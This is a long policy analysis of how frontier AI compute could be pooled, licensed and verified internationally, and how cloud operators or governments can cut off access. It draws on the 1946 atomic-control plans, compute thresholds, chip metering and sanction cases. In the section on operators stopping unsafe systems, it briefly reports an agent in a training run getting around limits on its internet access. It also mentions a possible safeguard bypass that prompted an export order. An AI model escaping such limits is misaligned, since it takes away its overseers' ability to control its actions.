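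Aligning with the United States might also rule out a joint project. The EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative for secure AI supply chains. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The department may not send the letter, but if it did and applied the rule broadly, a European government might have to choose between Pax Silica and a shared frontier model.

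### What governments agreed to in 2026

Most international agreements on advanced AI in 2026 concerned access and supply. At their June summit, the G7 leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up working groups on innovation, adoption, supply chains and security.

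The EU came closest to joint frontier training with the EUROPA consortium's multilingual model. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, presented it as proof that Europe could "match the best", according to Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026). The competition rules called for a model that would beat the leading systems on a range of relevant tasks, according to Key4biz's *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”*.

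EUROPA has little compute for training a frontier model. If its share of EuroHPC JU's machines is 11 million GPU-hours, and the GPUs are about as fast as H100s, it can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in its year. That is about 3% of what xAI used for Grok 4. The competition's organisers encouraged designs that activate only part of the model for each word, which reduces the compute needed, but American developers can use the same designs with many more chips.

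## Could an international body decide who may use frontier compute?

States that cannot afford to train a frontier model could still claim a say over who does, but they would need a licensing body. It would supply no compute itself and would forbid anyone to use more than a set amount without its permission. Euratom's exclusive right to contract applies when somebody buys nuclear fuel, so a similar right over compute would not cover a model that Google trains on chips it designed and houses itself, whereas a licence requirement would.

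Researchers have published several plans for such a body. With today's tools, it could control the training runs that developers and operators report honestly, and its inspectors could catch some of the larger lies, but it could not measure a run independently.

### The atomic plans of 1946

In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a position on atomic energy for talks at the United Nations. The committee's consultants, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), reported in March. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, they rejected the obvious solution, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would visit their plants.

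A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If countries may run such plants, an inspector has to judge what the owner intends to do with the product. Each country would also want as much capacity as the rules allowed, for fear that its rivals were doing the same. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gave this rivalry as the reason inspection could not work as the only control.

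*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still use radioactive materials for research and medicine, under licence. Inspection would be much easier, because any national enrichment plant would be illegal and nobody would have to prove what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would not gain a decisive lead. The report accepted that the United States would have to share its knowledge, and to some extent its installations, and would lose its monopoly sooner than it otherwise would.

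The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December, and its opposition then stopped the plan from going further.

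*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan attribute its failure to Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring within the United States. One concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

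Instead, the world adopted the arrangement that the consultants had thought hopeless. Countries run their own nuclear plants, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects them. It has done better than the consultants predicted, since most of its members have never built a bomb, but Iraq hid a weapons programme from its inspectors until 1991.

The consultants' argument applies rather well to data centres. The same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a dangerous one the next, and an inspector walking through the hall will see no difference.

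### Four plans for AI

All four plans start from a compute threshold, a total number of operations used in training. A regulator would prefer to judge a model by what it can do, but often learns that only after training.

The plan closest to the Atomic Development Authority is MAGIC. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI and a worldwide ban on all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs. In one version, governments would supervise runs between two thresholds and ban only those above the higher one. The laboratory, perhaps in Singapore, would be cut off from the internet and would stop building models if it could not show that they were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues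 leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban and what laws would enforce it.

Belfield would leave training to companies and the approval of large runs to their governments. A developer that planned a run above 10²⁶ operations would at first have to notify its government, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval before starting. An International AI Agency would write common standards and check that countries applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that failed the check.

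*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Pause Button" that would build licensing into the chip. Each chip would receive a budget of operations. When it had used them up, it would stop or slow drastically until the operator entered a new code from a national regulator or treaty body. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would use up a budget of 10²¹ operations in about a month, so its operator would need about twelve codes a year. The chip would not need an internet connection, because someone could deliver the code on a disk.

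*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that relies on AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that Britain, the United States and others set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set the threshold and test large models at intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to make it pause. A developer could apparently begin training without permission, so the institutes would have more of a power to stop runs than to license them. Unlike MAGIC, the treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

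| Plan | Threshold | Who gives permission | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ operations | Nobody; only MAGIC may train above it | Cloud companies, then member states checking one another | No chip exports to countries that stay out or break the rules |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | 10²⁶, rising over time | National regulators | Independent assessors and regulators; the agency audits | Halted runs, sanctions and loss of chips for companies; no large chip imports for countries |
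| Pause Button | An expert panel revises it; 10²⁵ is one example | A national regulator or treaty body | Auditors, using operators' logs and records from the chips | Chips stop; fines, bans or prosecution |
| Conditional treaty | AI Safety Institutes set it | The institutes, by not objecting | The institutes, accredited auditors and perhaps international inspectors | The government must pause the model |

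### What each threshold would forbid

The plans differ far more in their thresholds than in other respects. Scholefield and colleagues list several other proposals, including treaty drafts by Miotti and Wasil and by Bilge, a certification scheme by Trager and colleagues, and a plan from the campaign group PauseAI. The last column below assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

| Threshold | Where it appears | H100s that reach it in a month |
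|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC; Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; the EU's AI Act | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | Belfield; an American order of 2023 | 100,000 |

The lowest threshold would affect anyone who ran a single H100 continuously for a month, including many university groups, while the highest would affect only a few companies. EUROPA, the EU's multilingual model, may use about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so it would be illegal under MAGIC but exempt under Belfield's plan.

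Neither of the two laws in the table requires a licence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the model's developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The American order required developers to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### One run through the system

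Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s for 59 days, in a country that requires approval above 10²⁶ operations. The regulator would calculate the size of the run like this:

operations = number of chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

At 40% of peak speed, the run comes to 2 × 10²⁶ operations and needs a licence. The regulator would have the following evidence.

| Stage | Evidence | Who produces it |
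|---|---|---|
| Application | Size of the model, amount of data, safety plan | Developer |
| Start | Customer's identity, number of chips reserved | **Operator** |
| During the run | Chip-hours and network traffic | **Operator** |
| During the run | Electricity use, about 200 megawatts | Grid company |
| Safety test | A saved copy of the model | Developer |
| Inspection | Number of chips and their serial numbers | Inspector, who can compare them with the seller's records |
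| End | Total operations | Developer, using the **operator's** chip-hours |

Only the electricity reading and the inspection come from outside the two companies. They can show that the site is large and busy, and an inspector could find 20,000 undeclared chips, but neither source shows what the chips were calculating.

The total amount of computation is the least reliable figure. The operator's bill shows 142 million chip-hours, but the total also depends on what share of the chips' peak speed the developer's software reached. If the developer claimed only 19%, the run would fall just below the threshold and need no licence. A regulator could prevent this by assuming the same share for every developer, but some inefficient runs would then need licences even though their actual totals were below the threshold.

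A developer could also rent from four operators and split a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among them. Each operator would then see 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. The regulator would notice only if it added up all four reports and knew that the customers were acting for the same developer.

Google and a few other companies both develop models and operate the data centres that train them. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, the regulator has no second company's records to compare with Google's. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that their ban would need no new monitoring within a country because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. That is largely true if size is measured in chip-hours, but those records help little when the cloud company itself wants to break the rules.

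If the developer started without a licence, the operator could cut it off within minutes, but an international body would have to ask the operator's home government or the host state to order the operator to act.

### What chips can prove today

Better hardware might reduce the need for this trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips and rated how close each is to working. The ratings, from April 2026, are his own reading of the published literature, so secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies could be further along.

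| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Operators' billing records, electricity readings, site inspections, export controls, licences that depend on reports |
| Near term | Identity checks on customers, a registry of chips, locating chips by software |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations securely on the chip, proof of training, licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | Runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

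A regulator can already issue licences, but only based on what companies report. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported training compute in the EU, the United States or Britain.

The H100 already has counters that can count the operations it performs, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to alter them through its control software. One proposed alternative would add 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. Nobody has published a working prototype. Chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in 2026, a usable system would be ready between about 2032 and 2034.

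Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about a simple version of their licence, which they think could reach existing chips through a software update within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. It might be enough to control a cloud company that wanted to obey the law, but probably not a government unwilling to comply.

With proof of training, the developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used between them. A verifier would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training and check that it arrived at the same weights. This could reveal whether the developer had described the run truthfully, but researchers have not yet made the method secure and efficient enough for frontier models. To repeat 1% of the run in the example within the same 59 days, the verifier would need 1,000 H100s that both sides trusted,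 so even a licensing body that supplied no compute would have to own or borrow chips.

Locating chips is much closer to practical use. A server sends a coded request to the chip and times the response. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A few dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. This would help to find smuggled chips, though it wouldn't show what they were being used for.

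No chip will be safe from a government that has it in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that chips don't need to be that secure. A state could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to the thousands it needs for a frontier run would be very expensive and would leave traces. Inspectors would then have to find those traces, much as the IAEA looks for signs of tampering with its equipment. Ansari considers it more dangerous for a state to add a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip would then have it.

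### Do thresholds last?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so more capable models gradually fall below any fixed compute threshold. If we assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. About 1,200 H100s could then train it in a month, compared with 100,000 today.

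A developer can also get around a threshold without waiting. It can train a large model under licence, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that needs no licence. It can add abilities to a finished model through further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Or it can let the finished model spend longer on each answer, which improves the results without more training.

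Under most of the plans, someone would revise the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches earlier results with less compute, and Hausenloy and colleagues would also lower it over time. Belfield wants it to rise, so that it still covers only a few of the largest models. They disagree because their aims differ. A rising threshold gives governments an early look at each new generation of models, since the companies with the most compute will usually reach a dangerous ability first, but it does nothing about smaller developers who reach the same ability two years later. A falling threshold would stop them too, but the regulator would have to supervise a hundred times as many chip users, including many with harmless projects.

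The early look seems achievable with today's tools because so few companies are involved. A permanent cap on what anyone can build would need metering that doesn't exist yet, and would become harder to enforce every year.

### Countries that stay out

A developer that is refused a licence could move to a country that doesn't require one. Belfield compares such a country to a tax haven and expects control of the chip supply to solve the problem. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have companies at the bottlenecks in the supply chain, so those five countries could together cut a haven off from new chips. A registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

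This answer works against small countries, but not if the United States stays out. The other four could threaten to withhold parts and machines, but most of the world's AI chips are already in the United States. Scholefield and colleagues consider both American and Chinese membership essential. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because China is angry about export controls and Western countries fear spying. China would then have no reason to accept limits, which would give American developers a strong argument against accepting them too.

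The supply chain may not remain so concentrated. In Ansari's pessimistic case, Chinese chip factories and the spreading of training across many sites have weakened this control by about 2032, and in his optimistic case it lasts until about 2036. Secure metering could therefore arrive just as the countries that make chips lose the power to impose it on others. He recommends starting with national reporting rules and shared standards for registries, since these are possible now and a later treaty would need them.

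### Who would control the regulator?

Licensing can protect the companies that already have a licence, because they can afford the lawyers and safety tests and know more about their models than any official does. Ansari warns that they could use the system to keep out competitors and to restrict academic and open-source research. Belfield replies that with a high threshold, only five to ten companies would need approval, each for perhaps one or two runs a year.

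His reply works for universities but less well for a new company that wants to become the eleventh. The regulator would also have to recruit experts from the few companies it supervised. Scholefield and colleagues propose that public institutes run the most sensitive tests and that accredited private auditors check security and management. That reduces the conflict of interest, as long as developers don't choose and pay the auditors.

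MAGIC would take frontier development away from companies but concentrate power further. Hausenloy and colleagues promise all members a share of the benefits, and allow that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might replace the single site. They would have many countries join the ban but, for security, admit only a few to the most advanced research. A small member would have to give up its own frontier models and trust a laboratory whose work it could not see. Forethought's plan for an AGI project includes a similar ban, but at least offers the project's founders shares and kill switches.

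Chips that need a regular code raise the same problem, since whoever issues the codes could shut down another country's data centres. Some researchers propose requiring several governments to approve each large run. Ansari found no prototype of such a system, and nobody has settled what should happen if one government doesn't answer. If all of them must agree, any one can stop everyone's work. If a majority is enough, the minority must accept decisions about machines on its own soil, an arrangement much like the one the Soviet Union rejected in 1946.

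## What happens when an operator or its government withholds the compute?

Cloud companies and their home governments can already cut off foreign customers, and several have done so since 2025, though no international regulator can yet switch off another country's chips. A court may be able to stop an operator from dropping a customer for a better-paying one, but it can do much less about an operator that is obeying its own government. Even a buyer that wins in court may get only money, months after its services stopped. A multinational body's best protection is therefore the ability to move urgent work to another operator within days.

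### Commercial and technical refusals

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes programming software, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI, had bought Cursor. The dispute was about models, not raw compute, but a cloud company could drop a computing customer for the same reason. A body that belongs to ten states is unlikely to be bought, so the greater risk is that somebody buys its operator.

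An operator's insolvency tends to be less disruptive. UKCloud, which hosted computing for British public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. The Official Receiver, a public liquidator, kept the service running while customers moved elsewhere. A liquidator can do this as long as someone pays for staff and electricity, because nobody gains from switching the machines off.

An accident can cut off compute even when no one intends to withhold it. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline and destroyed a storage service for civil servants that had no backup elsewhere. The state owned the site, so a body that buys its own machines would still face this risk.

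A company may also stop its own systems because they have become unsafe. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Press reports described this mainly as a pause in training, so it is unclear whether paying customers lost much service. This case also concerned models, but a cloud company that found a serious security flaw in its control software might have to close a whole site. The contract should specify which customers would get their machines back first.

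### Legal orders

The American order against Anthropic on Friday 12 June 2026 was the clearest legal refusal of access so far. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that it arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued it because of a possible way to bypass safeguards on Fable 5's use in cybersecurity, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and called the order a misunderstanding.

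Anthropic's suspension also affected Americans, though selected American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Foreign customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

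National Law Review calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The directive did not cover computing time, so a European laboratory could still have rented accelerators from an American cloud company that weekend. Anthropic's older models also stayed available.

An earlier American rule, published by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have limited exports of the chips themselves worldwide. Ten EU members, including France and Germany, were among the close allies that could buy almost freely. The other 17, including Portugal and Poland, each faced a general cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. A large gigafactory in Portugal, at its planned full size of 100,000 chips, would have needed twice the country's cap, so its operator would have had to obtain special authorisation. The Trump administration dropped the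 rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The remaining controls were aimed mainly at China and other countries under American arms embargoes. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case.

European sanctions can also interrupt services outside Europe. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended Nayara's email and office software in India. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service about a week later, before any ruling. Microsoft could have suspended access to rented accelerators just as quickly.

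### Political pressure

In September 2025 Microsoft ended some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands, and employees and campaigners had protested. Microsoft relied on its own terms, which don't allow mass surveillance of civilians, and no government had ordered it to act. The unit had reportedly moved its data by then, so it lost less than a customer without an alternative would have.

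Governments can also apply pressure without issuing an order. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. Such a threat gives a buyer nothing to challenge in court. It can also divide a multinational body, because a member without a digital tax may blame the members that have one.

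### How American law applies abroad

American export controls cover American chips wherever they are and, under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Sanctions forbid American companies and citizens to deal with a named customer, and foreign banks that ignore them may lose access to dollars.

The US Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use of a chip as an export of that chip, so sanctions would be a simpler way than export controls for a government to stop a foreign customer from renting computing time. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

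A government can also have its own orders filled first, which has much the same effect as India's halt on vaccine exports had on COVAX. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. It also protects companies from damages for obeying, at least in American courts.

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with listed American sanctions against Cuba and Iran. In November 2018, after the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran, the German phone company Telekom Deutschland cut off the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli. Within two weeks, a Hamburg court ordered the company to keep providing the service for the normal notice period. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a termination that breaches the statute is void, but that judges must consider whether continuing the contract would do the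 company disproportionate harm. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

American controls on AI chips and models are not on the statute's list. The European Commission could propose adding them. If they were added, a European buyer would have a much stronger claim against an operator in the EU, and the operator would have to break either European or American law.

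### What the buyer can claim

Suppose a body rents 10,000 accelerators at €2 an hour each, or €14.6 million a month. Cloud contracts typically provide service credits, refunds that grow with the length of an outage, up to the whole monthly bill. But if the only spare machines available cost €4 an hour, replacing a lost month costs €29.2 million. The contract will usually exclude most further losses, and it may excuse the operator completely if a government has made the service illegal.

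The body could negotiate a fixed payment that the operator would owe for withholding compute, even under a government order. The operator would charge for this risk, but the price would at least indicate how likely it thinks such an order is. Like the penalties in the gigafactory contract, the payment would deter a commercial breach more than it would deter a refusal required by law.

A court order to perform the contract works when the operator is able to obey it. The contract's choice of law matters because a customer can generally demand performance in Germany, whereas English courts tend to prefer damages. A judge in Europe can fine the operator's local subsidiary every day, but cannot make engineers in Seattle restore a customer's account.

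A right to take over operation, often called a step-in right, is more useful when the operator is insolvent or incompetent. The buyer needs the passwords, maintenance contracts and a replacement crew in advance. It also needs suppliers that will keep working with the new operator, as the Dutch government found with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. In September 2025 the government issued an order under a 1952 law on scarce goods that let it block the company's decisions. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of the company's chips, and carmakers soon ran short. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

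Using several suppliers helps most when they answer to different governments. The following example assumes that each operator has a 5% chance of a long failure of its own in a given year, and that there is a 2% chance that Washington bars all American operators from serving the body. Both figures are invented.

| Operators | Chance that all of them fail the body in a year |
|---|---|
| One American | 6.9% |
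| Two American | 2.2% |
| One American and one European | 0.3% |

The last row holds only if the American order does not affect the European operator. Spare capacity also costs money. To keep 10,000 chips after losing one of two equal suppliers, the body has to rent 20,000. With five equal suppliers, 12,500 are enough, but each supplier's block of 2,500 is too small for the largest training runs.

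A treaty organisation is also protected by legal immunity. Its members' courts usually can't hear claims against it, and its host state can't search or seize its property. If such a body owned its machines, Portugal could not lawfully requisition them in an emergency. But immunity does not oblige a company to serve the organisation. The International Criminal Court has immunities in the Netherlands, where it sits, and the United States is not a member. After the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor in February 2025, he lost his Microsoft email account, according to the Associated Press. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

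### What Europe could withhold in return

Leicht's plan for a frontier model relied on a threat to withhold ASML's lithography machines. According to *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank, this probably doesn't give Europe much independent power. A company in San Diego builds ASML's light sources, and important work on its optics takes place in Connecticut. American export rules already apply to ASML's sales, and Washington has used them to influence Dutch export policy. Withholding the machines could therefore also stop deliveries of the American parts that ASML needs.

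The EU also has a law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023. It lets the EU respond with tariffs, limits on foreign services and exclusion from public contracts. But first the Commission must examine the case, member states must agree that coercion has taken place, and the EU must try negotiation. This can take most of a year, so the law is better suited to deterring a long dispute than to restoring service after a sudden cut-off.

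ICLE would instead have Europe build so many data centres that American companies came to rely on them, so that Washington would hurt its own companies if it provoked a dispute. The idea is sensible, but it would take years to work and would increase the number of machines in Europe that American companies control.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed new rules on whose cloud services public bodies may use. The main reasons given in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) are that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market and that foreign law could force them to hand over data or interrupt the service. CADA would also cover AI systems that a provider runs remotely for its customers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal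 for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026).

Public bodies would choose among services at four "assurance levels". The table combines the Commission's text with summaries from ICLE and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

| Level | Control from outside the EU | Other main requirements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | A public statement of conformity, after a review of where the service and data are located | Self-assessment |
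| 2 | Allowed if the provider localises the service in the EU and guards against foreign access, interruption and sanctions | A "substantial" cybersecurity certificate | Independent audit |
| 3 | Only from countries that the Commission recognises | The same certificate; staff who are EU citizens | Independent audit |
| 4 | Forbidden | A "high" certificate; EU-citizen staff; no foreign control over how the software develops | Independent audit |

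Level 1 would be the default. Each member state would assess its public services within a year of CADA's entry into force and decide which need a higher level. The Commission could overrule those decisions. According to ICLE, the Commission expects about 10% of public uses to need levels 3 or 4. A public body could depart from the higher levels if no adequate service existed or the cost was disproportionate. A body that had to change provider would have 12 months to do so, subject to technical feasibility and continuity of service, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

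To win recognition for level 3, a foreign country must have no legal means of making a provider interrupt its service or obey sanctions that European law does not accept. It must also have no measures that impede the supply of the latest technology. The United States would probably fail both conditions. An American company could still qualify for level 2, but it would have to show that it could withstand orders that its parent is legally bound to obey. CADA would let customers seek compensation when a provider breaches its duties, so the company might have to compensate them even if the US government had forced the breach.

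CADA also contains a small step toward pooling. If at least three member states pooled computing time for a frontier AI project recognised by the Commission, the EU would at least match their contribution from its share of EuroHPC JU's machines, as far as free capacity allowed. Three states that gave two million GPU-hours each would receive at least six million more. The total of 12 million would be about as much as EUROPA may get, and the project would compete with EUROPA for the same machines.

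CADA is still a proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November. Parliament's lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented their draft changes on 11 November, but these are not yet Parliament's position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The negotiators want accredited auditors and common EU standards, so that providers can't choose the most lenient country. They would also apply similar assessments to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. If CADA took effect at the end of 2027, the first required changes of provider could take until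 the end of 2029.

### The dispute over ownership

ICLE accepts that Europe needs to reduce its dependence but objects to the ownership and citizenship rules at levels 3 and 4. A foreign government can still impose sanctions on a European company, put pressure on its bank or stop its supply of chips. Foreign courts can also order it to hand over data. In *King v. OVH*, an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVH to produce customer data from servers in France and elsewhere because the company did business in Canada. OVH has appealed.

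ICLE thinks concentrating critical work among a few European providers could even make interruptions worse. It would keep the requirements for migration plans and emergency operation, apply them to providers of every nationality, and reserve the ownership ban for adversaries such as China. It expects pressure from an ally to be easier to contest and reverse. The June order was reversed after 19 days, which is quick for a trade dispute but a long interruption for a hospital.

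Supporters point to the risk of being cut off. Van Lanschot warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off". The Commission's Henna Virkkunen has said that no provider of critical services should hold a "kill switch". Eurosmart (2026), a digital security industry association, wants strict levels and regular reviews, because a provider's owners and suppliers can change after it passes an audit. European providers also have a commercial interest in strict levels, which would keep American competitors out of part of the market.

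ICLE is right that European ownership would not have preserved anyone's access to Fable 5. At most, CADA could have kept the most sensitive services from depending on it. But ICLE concedes that European ownership helps when a foreign parent company orders its European subsidiary to cut off a customer. ICLE considers this a narrow case, but such an order is probably the fastest way for a body that rents from an American cloud company to lose all its compute.

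### An order against a ten-state body

Suppose the ten European states in the earlier example rent 10,000 accelerators in Portugal from an American cloud company's local subsidiary. Most are training a model, and 1,000 run services for hospitals and tax offices. On a Friday evening, the US government imposes sanctions on the states' joint body and forbids American companies to serve it.

The order may not formally bind the Portuguese subsidiary, since only some American sanctions extend to foreign subsidiaries. This makes little difference at first, because the parent company manages customer accounts from the United States. Its staff can close the body's accounts within minutes, and anyone who wilfully breaks the sanctions risks up to 20 years in prison. The training run stops, and the body loses any progress made since the last saved copy. If that copy is in the same data centre, the body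 can't reach it either.

On Monday the body's lawyers ask a court in Lisbon for an urgent order. They may get one within two weeks, as Bank Melli did in Hamburg, if the contract falls under Portuguese law and doesn't excuse the operator. The subsidiary could then reply that it has the machines but can't reopen the accounts. Daily fines would put pressure on the parent, but probably less than the threat of prosecution at home.

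Portugal could requisition the data centre if a law allowed it and the owner received fair compensation. Portuguese engineers would then control the building, the electricity and the chips. If the site used standard Nvidia servers, the engineers could erase them and install open-source control software, which might take weeks. Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips would be much harder to run without help from the company that made them. Portuguese banks and businesses that used the same site could lose their own service if the parent company withdrew its support. Portugal would bear most of the losses from a dispute undertaken on behalf of ten countries, so the body's founding agreement should specify who compensates it.

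If the US government gave way after 19 days, as it did in June, the body would have lost 4.56 million chip-hours, worth €9.1 million. The body could delay its training run but not its service to the hospitals, so it should already have the hospitals' software, data and model weights at a second site run by a European operator. Renting 1,000 chips there would cost about €17.5 million a year, a tenth of the cost of the main contract.

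If a European company had run the Portuguese site from the start, the US government could not have closed the accounts through a parent company. It could have threatened the operator's American business, its bank or its supply of new chips, and the operator might have given in, but the machines would probably still have been running on Monday morning.
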